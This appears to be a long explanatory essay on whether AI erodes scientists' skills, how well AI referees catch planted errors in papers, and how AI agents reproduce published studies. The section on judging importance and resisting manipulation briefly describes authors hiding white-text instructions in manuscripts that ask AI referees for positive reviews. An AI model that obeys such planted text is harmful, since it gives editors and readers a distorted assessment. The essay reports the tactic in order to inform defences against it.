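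Some of the skill that people now worry about scientists losing was never widespread. Many scientists had little training in programming even before AI could do it for them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites a 2014 survey of 417 researchers at British universities. More than half developed their own software, and a fifth of those had no training in software development.

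This history is only partly reassuring. Statistics packages such as SPSS compute whichever test the researcher chooses, so scientists kept practising their judgement when they used them. An AI agent can also choose the test, write the code and interpret the result.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to flag suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

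The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the study was observational. In the later period, doctors did some procedures with AI and others without. If patients who were more likely to have adenomas tended to get the AI, the detection rate in the other procedures would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The season or some other change at the centres could also have affected the rate.

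*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

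The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, and it doesn't rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp, which would take the rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The adjusted Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate while they had it, and people may depend less on a tool that doesn't help them. Together, the two studies make deskilling in colonoscopy plausible but far from established.

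Evidence from other professions is mixed. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant. When it broke down, they still handled chats faster than they had before using it.

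Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had used AI for drafting later did better without it than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or poorly than in the comparison group. The researchers interpreted this to mean that AI helped some juniors learn faster but did the work that others would have learned from.

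### Do beginners learn less?

Shen and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers who had to use an unfamiliar programming library. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, though news reports and papers often call it 17% lower. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average.

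The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is the most worrying result for checking. The library was new to these engineers, so they hadn't lost a skill. They had written working code with it but learned less about how to tell when such code is wrong. The trial was small and quizzed them straight after the task, so it can't show whether they would have caught up with more experience.

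*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5, preloaded with the answers, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group skipped 20% of these problems, and the control group skipped 11%.

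This experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. As a result, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group stayed in the analysis, compared with 120 of the 163 in the control group. The researchers pointed this out and ran a second experiment with 667 people, in which everyone first took a short test without AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, with the AI group at 71% and the control group at 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough that it could be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found worse performance after AI help.

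The better estimate is therefore a modest loss after about 15 minutes. Participants' pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, so part of the effect may be that they were less motivated once the easy answers were gone. That is different from losing a skill, though a tired referee might react in much the same way.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and staff watched the students to enforce this. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21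 standard deviations) ahead, and graders also rated their new essays, written without AI, higher than the control group's.

The results are less contradictory than they look. Liu's participants were practising a procedure they had probably learned at school, and the AI could do all the practice for them. The Middlebury students had to learn unfamiliar material for a test that affected their pay, and most of those who used AI asked it for explanations. Neither experiment provides much evidence about the judgement scientists develop over years of practice.

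AI can also help people learn a practical skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI went on to have better quality scores in colonoscopies they performed independently. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

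In several of these experiments, people who asked AI for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked it for answers. Liu and colleagues' second experiment gives the clearest figures.

| Group | People | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No access to AI | 277 | 77% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Had AI but said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% |

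There is good reason to expect such a difference, because people learn by recalling what they know, getting stuck, and finding and correcting their own mistakes. An explanation can leave much of that work to the learner, while a finished answer removes it.

But the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may already have been more able or more motivated. The last row of the table shows that people who had AI but didn't use it solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the control group, even though the two groups worked under nearly the same conditions. AI help can't explain this, so they were probably better at fractions or more willing to try. Likewise, those who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated, which could account for some of their poor results. The groups had similar scores on a short test at the start, but it contained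 only three easy problems and may have missed real differences.

The same difficulty affects the other experiments. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers who asked for explanations learned more than those who delegated the coding, but they had chosen to work that way. Contractor and Reyes classified only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven students, as mainly having AI do the work for them. Fan points out that researchers can randomly assign access to a chatbot, but not what people type into it or how hard they think about the reply.

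Researchers can, however, randomise what the tool offers, as Bastani and colleagues (2025) did with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Those whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better on the practice problems, and their exam results were not clearly better or worse than the control group's. This is much stronger evidence that the tool's design matters, because giving hints avoided most or all of the harm.

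Wu and colleagues randomly varied how many points participants lost each time they asked AI for help. Those with smaller deductions made about twice as many requests, although even this difference was statistically weak. When they later worked without AI, they were as accurate as the other groups but took longer. Deducting points is a useful way to change people's behaviour without telling them how to think, but the study was too small to settle much.

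Larger trials can give positive results when teachers plan how students will use AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities (2026)* found an improvement among 4,768 students in classes where instructors had written a plan for using AI and explained how it might affect learning. The researchers left out ten classes because they couldn't be sure that students had done the assessments without AI. They hadn't planned this exclusion, but without it they might have mistaken the AI's performance for the students'.

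### How little is known about working scientists

Almost none of this evidence comes from scientists doing research. The little that does mostly describes how they use AI or what they think about it, rather than what they can do without it.

O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 accounts from researchers, most of them at American universities, who had used AI for a programming task. About 53% said they had run the code to see whether it was acceptable. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. Running code catches crashes, but a script that counts some patients twice may run without an error.

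Researchers' confidence in their checks was not reliably correlated with how they had checked, but it was correlated with their confidence in the AI and in themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, and experienced programmers trusted themselves more, but both groups checked in similar ways. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same survey, covered 868 researchers. The strongest predictor of how productive they felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once.

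These are signs of weak checking, not of deskilling. The survey has no earlier measurement to compare with, and scientists often tested their code informally before they had AI. People's accounts of a single task may also leave out some of what they did.

Other sources are more anecdotal. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills (2026)* quotes an online commenter who often uses AI to write code for data analysis and simulations because they lack the expertise to write it themselves. Such remarks show that some people now produce analyses they couldn't have written, but not how common this is or whether those people could find an error.

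The longest record of people's skills comes from competitive programming, where Yao followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe AI use and instead looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill after the release of ChatGPT, by about 6% of the average gain. There was no clear association among users who had qualified for elite contests that prohibit AI. The signs may have causes other than AI use, and contest problems have definite right answers, which research questions often lack.

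In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth argues that the decisive studies of scientists' thinking will probably never exist, because nobody could make enough established scientists either write their own grant proposals or hand them to AI for a decade. He is probably right about effects on whole careers, but skill at checking should be easier to study. Researchers could give scientists an analysis with planted errors, count how many they find without AI, and repeat the test with new errors after a year in which some of them had delegated their analyses to AI. Each test would take a scientist an afternoon.

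### Does a checker need to be able to do the work?

Bisht and colleagues argue that scientists need the same skills to check results as to produce them, so a scientist who loses those skills would be worse at both. They say people need tacit knowledge to evaluate an unexpected proposal from an AI system, and acquire that knowledge by doing research. They compare AI with the calculator, which schools adopted without removing arithmetic from the curriculum. Someone who has never done long multiplication can still use a calculator, but is less likely to notice an answer that is ten times too large.

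Research on programming gives this argument some support. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which novices had trouble understanding AI-generated code even when it was correct. In Shen and Tamkin's study, engineers let AI do more of the coding and then did worst at diagnosing errors. Neither result proves that people must write code to learn to check it, because nobody in these studies had been trained specifically in checking.

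People can check some kinds of work that they could not do themselves. Many chess players who could never find a forced checkmate in five moves can confirm one by going through the possible replies. A customs officer can use a test kit to identify a drug without knowing how to make it. Statisticians sometimes detect invented data in fields where they have never run an experiment, using patterns that experimenters in those fields would not think to look for.

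Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists but could not do their work. In a test reported by *Nature* in 2006, he and a physicist in the field each answered a set of questions about it, and nine other experts tried to tell from the answers which of them was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins. He calls this "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to practise it. But it took him many years of conversation with people who had the practical skill, and answering questions well isn't the same as finding a mistake in somebody's data.

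Whether someone needs to be able to do the work in order to check it depends mainly on whether they can test the result without knowing how it was reached. The chess player can use the rules and the customs officer can use the kit. A chemist can likewise test a new catalyst without knowing how an AI system found it. Experience of doing the work matters more when a checker has to judge choices made along the way, such as whether a biologist was right to discard 12 blurred images. No rule settles that, and someone who has taken thousands of such images is much better able to recognise a bad excuse for discarding them.

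Much scientific checking is at least partly of this second kind, so skill loss would probably weaken it. But scientists don't need to keep every skill. A biologist who can no longer compute a variance by hand has lost little, because a computer can check the calculation. It would be far worse if nobody in the laboratory could still recognise a contaminated sample.

### Skills that can end with a generation

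A field can lose a skill even if no individual scientist does, because the experts can retire before anyone has learned it from them.

Mathematicians faced this problem with the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof filled more than 10,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by about 100 authors. In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced that the proof was complete. Young mathematicians then had little reason to enter a field whose main problem seemed solved, and the people who knew how the articles fitted together were growing older.

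Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore set out to write a new, shorter version of the proof, collected in one place. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. Others joined the project, which had reached ten volumes by 2023. Specialists also recognised that one part of the original proof was incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two books totalling more than 1,200 pages.

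A formal proof such as Axiom's can now preserve the logic even if all the specialists are gone. But people still need the specialists' familiarity with the groups to judge the definitions, and a formal proof can't preserve that.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could die out with the last people who had it, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it. They interviewed American weapons designers, who had extensive written records and elaborate computer simulations. But the simulations were approximations, and the designers relied on judgement to decide how far to trust them. The designers had developed that judgement by working with older colleagues and comparing their predictions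 with the results of nuclear tests, which the United States stopped in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that countries which built the bomb later had to work out a great deal for themselves, even when they had information from earlier programmes.

An American experiment from the 1960s suggests that reinvention may be easier than this implies. According to Nautilus, the weapons laboratory at Livermore chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified information. They produced one in about three years, but nobody built or tested the device, so the experiment didn't show whether they had the practical knowledge to make it work. They also knew from the start that such a weapon was possible. Future mathematicians could likewise relearn the theory of finite simple groups from the published volumes,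 but a newcomer in the 1980s who read that the proof was complete would have had little chance of noticing that part of it was missing.

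## How well do AI referees find errors in papers?

AI may be able to do some of the work of checking papers when people lack the time or skill. An AI referee is a system, usually built on a large language model, that reads a manuscript and writes a report on it. People use such systems to find errors, judge whether a paper is important enough to publish, and improve human referees' reports. A system can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Researchers know most about error-finding, because they can plant a mistake in a paper and see whether the system reports it.

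### How an AI referee works

The simplest AI referee is a language model given a paper and a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested several models this way. More detailed instructions helped some of them a great deal. With a 978-line prompt about what to check, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 37% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, up from 12% with the one-sentence request. GPT-5.5 found about 61% with either prompt.

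Larger systems divide the work into stages. The AI conference AAAI had one built for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how it worked:

1. Software converted the PDF into text with readable equations and tables, and the model received both versions.
2. The model examined the paper five times, looking in turn at its overall argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance.
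3. It could run Python code to test calculations while it examined the experiments and correctness, and search the web for related work while it assessed significance.
4. It combined its findings into a draft report.
5. It searched the draft for unsupported claims and mistakes, then revised it.

The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which authors use before they submit, also splits the paper into segments, and it uses more computing on the difficult ones. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking a hard proof can use up all the text a model can handle at once. A separate agent examines each segment with the whole paper as context. A final agent then merges the reports and uses web search to remove references to papers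 or theorems that don't exist.

AI systems don't always use the tools they are given. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, access to an online archive of papers, but it never retrieved any of the works a manuscript cited. Their own system, Skepthical, must retrieve and read the cited works. In astrophysics, it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature well.

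### Tests on papers with known errors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) tested AI models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged and that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Models also rarely found the same errors when the researchers ran them again. The widely quoted 21% figure describes models from early 2025, though *The Verification Bottleneck* gives it as the performance of current AI.

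Jayaram and colleagues repeated part of this test on 29 errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55%) with a single request, and PAT found 26 (90%). The 90% is not directly comparable with the earlier 21%, because the earlier test included duplicated images, which o3 never detected, and the newer test used a more lenient grader. In the earlier test, o3 found about 63% of the equation and proof errors when given four attempts per paper. The papers date from 2024 or later, so the newer model may also have seen some of the retraction notices during training.

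Zubeldia and colleagues avoided that last problem by planting 357 errors in 30 papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. They changed numbers, equations and descriptions of cited work, and introduced more general faults such as an abstract that contradicts the results.

| System | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
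| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, can write something that looks like a review but found almost none of the errors. A convincing report is therefore poor evidence that a system has checked the paper. Skepthical led in astrophysics, but GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors there when given a shorter version of the detailed prompt, a result statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's.

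In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times found no more errors, but different models missed different ones, and all the systems together found 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it reported all measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful referee would ask whether the authors had tried several measures and reported only those that worked.

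The best systems in these tests usually found between 60% and 80% of planted errors. They may do better or worse on the errors that scientists actually make. AI models planted the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, and may have planted more of the kinds that other models find easily. Litvak made the errors harder to find after the first set proved too easy. Most of these tests also covered only errors that a reader can find in the manuscript and the works it cites, not coding errors or invented data.

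Nobody gave these papers to human referees for comparison, but some evidence suggests that people miss many errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, another large AI conference. A computer can easily look up every reference, which referees seldom do.

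### What 60% recall would mean for a journal

Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 50 of which contain a serious error. Its AI referee has 60% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the sound papers.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI referee gives a warning | 30 | about 48 | about 78 |
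| AI referee gives no warning | 20 | about 902 | about 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system catches 30 of the 50 flawed papers. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 sound papers, or about 48. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is therefore 30/78, or about 39%, even though it rarely flags a sound paper.

Such a system could still be useful. An editor would have about 78 papers to examine closely instead of 1,000, and would find 30 serious errors among them. But the editor couldn't reject a paper just because it had a warning, or assume that a paper without one was sound. About 2% of the papers without a warning would still contain a serious error, compared with 5% of all submissions.

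Precision also depends on how common errors are, just as the reliability of accepted papers does. If 250 of the 1,000 papers had a serious error, the same system's precision would be 80%.

Real AI referees raise several points per paper rather than giving a single warning. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran Skepthical on the 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, it raised 106 points, about seven per paper. The AI judges and automatic checks in the study classed only three of these (2.8%) as clearly false. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the system would wrongly report a serious error in a sound paper. An editor would also have to decide which of the seven or so points mattered.

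Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. The study classed 30% of those from the leading systems as false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

False criticisms are less of a problem for authors, who know their own work and can quickly dismiss them. In a survey of authors who tried PAT before submitting to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, 91% found its feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 65% said it was mostly or entirely factual. An editor who hasn't worked through the proof would find it much harder to tell which objections to ignore.

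### What happened when conferences tried AI

In late 2024, ICLR tested whether AI could improve referees' reports on papers submitted to its 2025 conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive AI feedback. The system looked for vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered. Referees whose reviews were selected received private suggestions about an hour after submitting them, and could ignore the suggestions.

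Of the referees who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. Referees were chosen at random to receive the feedback, so it very probably caused the extra revisions. But the system didn't look for errors in the papers, so the trial doesn't show whether referees became better at finding them.

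AAAI gave every paper in full review a clearly labelled AI report alongside at least two human ones. The AI report contained no score or recommendation. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated the AI reports higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, where the AI reports scored 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale. The AI reports were rated worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

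About 47% of the committee members who responded said the AI had raised a concern that a human referee would have struggled to catch. About 49% said it had overlooked something that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The respondents had volunteered and knew which reports came from AI, so their ratings may partly reflect what they already thought of AI. The pilot also had no control group, so it can't show whether AAAI accepted fewer flawed papers as a result.

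ICML ran a randomised trial of its rules for referees in 2026. Kim and colleagues compared a ban on language models with a policy that let referees use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge papers. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers in one group and 26.5% in the other, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews were slightly longer when referees could use AI.

Neither policy allowed referees to hand over their judgement to AI, so this result doesn't show that AI reviewing has no effect. Many referees also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and over a third of them had done so in a way the policy prohibited.

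### How many reviews does AI already write?

A common estimate is that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR's 2026 conference. The estimate comes from a blog post by Pangram, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), though Ma attributes it to a study in *Nature*. Pangram sells the AI detector that *Organization Science* used. The detector classified 15,899 ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. When Pangram tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classified none as fully AI-generated.

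Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram's software independently in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. It identified 98.3% of the reviews that AI had written from scratch and flagged none of the unpolished human reviews, although it may have seen some of those during training. But it also classified as AI-generated 3.1% of the human reviews that a language model had only polished, so Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% may be too high.

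Polishing alone would probably not change the estimate much. Suppose AI wrote a share x of the reviews, and people wrote the rest but had AI polish every one. The detector would then flag a share of 0.983x + 0.031(1 − x) as AI-written. Setting this equal to 0.21 gives x ≈ 0.19. The error could be larger if referees polish their reviews in ways that are harder to recognise. Saha and colleagues found that the software mistook polished reviews for AI-written ones more often when people also gave the model the paper or didn't tell it to preserve the content.

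It is also unclear what should count as an AI-written review. One referee may read the paper carefully, write a page of notes and have AI turn them into prose, while another may upload the paper without reading it. Software that analyses only the text can't reliably identify whose judgement it contains. About one review in five is a reasonable estimate of the amount of AI-written text, but not of how many referees skipped the paper. Even a small error rate can do serious harm if a conference punishes individuals. At an error rate of 3.1%, a conference with 10,000 polished human reviews would wrongly accuse referees of having AI write about 310 of them.

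### Judging importance and resisting manipulation

AI referees seem to be worse at judging a paper's importance than at finding its errors. The most common complaint in written comments about AAAI's pilot was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 faults in papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt found 43% of them and the AAAI system found 64%, but the system found only 45% of the faults that concerned significance. One of its earlier stages had found 53% of the significance faults, so some were lost when it compiled the final report.

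In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI scores on 8,015 ICLR papers that had both, using Pangram's labels to tell them apart. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, human scores ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and AI scores did so about 71% of the time. This measures how well the scores match the conference's decisions, not how well they reflect the papers' quality. The comparison favours people because the conference relied on referees' scores to make those decisions.

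Conference decisions are themselves an unreliable standard. In 2014 NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same papers, and according to Thakkar and colleagues they disagreed on about 25% of decisions. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted. If they had each chosen a quarter at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers, so they did only somewhat better than chance.

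In Baumann and colleagues' simulation with 60 papers, scores from different AI referees agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.49) than with human scores (0.15). The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for a GPT model and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human referees. The AI referees often asked the same questions about very different papers. For example, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers.

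AI referees may agree only because they share a preference, which can make them look more reliable than they are. Baumann and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a language model each paper and an AI review of it, then asking for a rewrite. The AI referees' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, although nobody did any new research or checked the new versions. The rewritten papers also became more alike. A clearer paper may deserve a slightly better score, but authors could use the same method to make weak research look stronger.

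Some authors have tried to influence AI referees by hiding instructions in their papers, such as a request in white text for a positive review. Most conferences prohibit this, and software can search for hidden text. Rewriting a paper to suit an AI referee is harder to prevent, because many conferences allow authors to use AI to improve their writing.

Human referees can be influenced too. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) notes that they tend to favour prestigious authors, and that earlier tests found similar biases in AI referees. But an author usually can't find out beforehand which people will referee a paper, and can't ask them to score many drafts. If a journal uses a publicly available AI referee, an author can run it on successive drafts and submit the one that scores best. A journal could make this harder by keeping its prompts private and changing models,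 but that would also make it harder for outsiders to test how well its AI referee works.

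## What does it show when an AI reproduces a study?

Finding the coding errors that AI referees can't see in a manuscript requires getting the data and code and running the analysis. AI agents can now do this for thousands of papers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied one system to 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. An earlier project to reproduce 110 social-science papers involved 347 researchers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026).

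When an AI's numbers match a study's, readers learn that the study's data and analysis produce the published result, but they learn much less about whether the result is true.

### How an agent reproduces a paper

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, describe a system for political science papers. A Claude model decides what to do next and how to respond to error messages, but ordinary program code does all the calculations. The same version of the system therefore gives the same numbers every time. A full reproduction has six steps:

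1. Obtain the data and code. The software finds the link in the paper and downloads the replication package, which contains the data, code and instructions that the authors deposited.
2. Rebuild the software environment. An old script may need a discontinued version of a statistics program, or look for a file on the author's own laptop. The agent has to fix this without changing the analysis.
3. Run the analysis. The software runs all the code and records every regression coefficient, a number that estimates how much one quantity changes with another.
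4. Compare the numbers. The software rounds each coefficient to as many decimal places as the paper gives and looks for an exact match. If some don't match, it makes up to three attempts to fix the problem.
5. Test other reasonable analyses. An agent might leave out unusual cases or measure the outcome differently. Xu and Yang's system runs a fixed set of tests for particular research designs.
6. Report. The software saves its logs and comparisons so that a person can trace any mismatch.

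People still do some of this work. Xu and Yang chose which results the system should try to match, and people reviewed the failures. Somebody also has to apply for access to confidential data. The fifth step takes the most judgement because it requires deciding which alternatives are reasonable. Some researchers now leave this to agents too.

In step four, the software compares every coefficient from the code with every coefficient in the paper's tables, so code that produces thousands of numbers could match a few by chance. Xu and Yang also didn't require the standard errors, which measure uncertainty, to match.

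### How well agents do with the authors' code

In 2024 the Institute for Replication, which organises reproductions of social-science research, ran a randomised trial comparing people and AI, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The institute assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams had no AI, and some could use ChatGPT however they liked. A third group, the AI-led teams, had to do everything through ChatGPT, without looking at the paper, data or code themselves.

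| | People only | People with AI help | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time for those that succeeded | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The 37% is now mainly of historical interest because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. More worryingly, the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, though they reproduced about as many papers. One possible reason is that people read less of the code when ChatGPT can run it for them. But the trial used only 12 papers, and it can't show whether people would miss as many errors with a better model.

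Scores on standard tests have risen quickly since then. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun the code of published papers. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that the best agent in 2024 got 19% of the benchmark's hardest tasks right, and that a later one reached 51%. They also tried two newer agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench. Both got everything right, but when the researchers removed titles and authors' names from the files, Claude Code fully reproduced 81% of the papers and Codex 69%. The agents may therefore have got some of their earlier results by recognising the papers.

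Alizadeh and colleagues also made their own test from 54 papers, again without identifying details. Claude Code reproduced every tested result in 78% of the papers, and Codex did so in 36%.

K-Dense, a company that develops AI agents for research, says in its blog post *Reproduction, Not Generation, Is AI's Killer App for Science* that agents now reproduce most published findings. Its evidence is the 78% from Alizadeh and colleagues' test, which doesn't support so broad a claim. Those researchers had first run the code themselves and, apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, kept only results that came out the same three times. The 78% is therefore the share of papers that an agent could reproduce when people already had. K-Dense acknowledges this limit later in the post.

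Xu and Yang's results come from a less selective sample. They drew 384 papers from three leading political science journals and found accessible materials for 251. Their system fully reproduced 237 of those, or 94.4%. In business research, *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) reports that the authors' code gave exactly the published value in 279 of 301 cases. Rerunning code is therefore close to a solved problem when the materials are complete.

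### What happens without the code

An agent has to make many more decisions if it writes the analysis itself. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but not the results, from 48 papers that people had already reproduced using the original code. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the new coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. This is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best agent also did considerably better than guessing on size, with over 80% of its coefficients falling within the original 95% confidence intervals.

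In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the papers and data for 180 studies from SCORE, a large credibility programme, but not the original code. The agent produced a usable estimate for 169 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% of these, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%. Some of the estimates should differ from the originals, because for some studies the original data were unavailable and the agent had data from a later replication.

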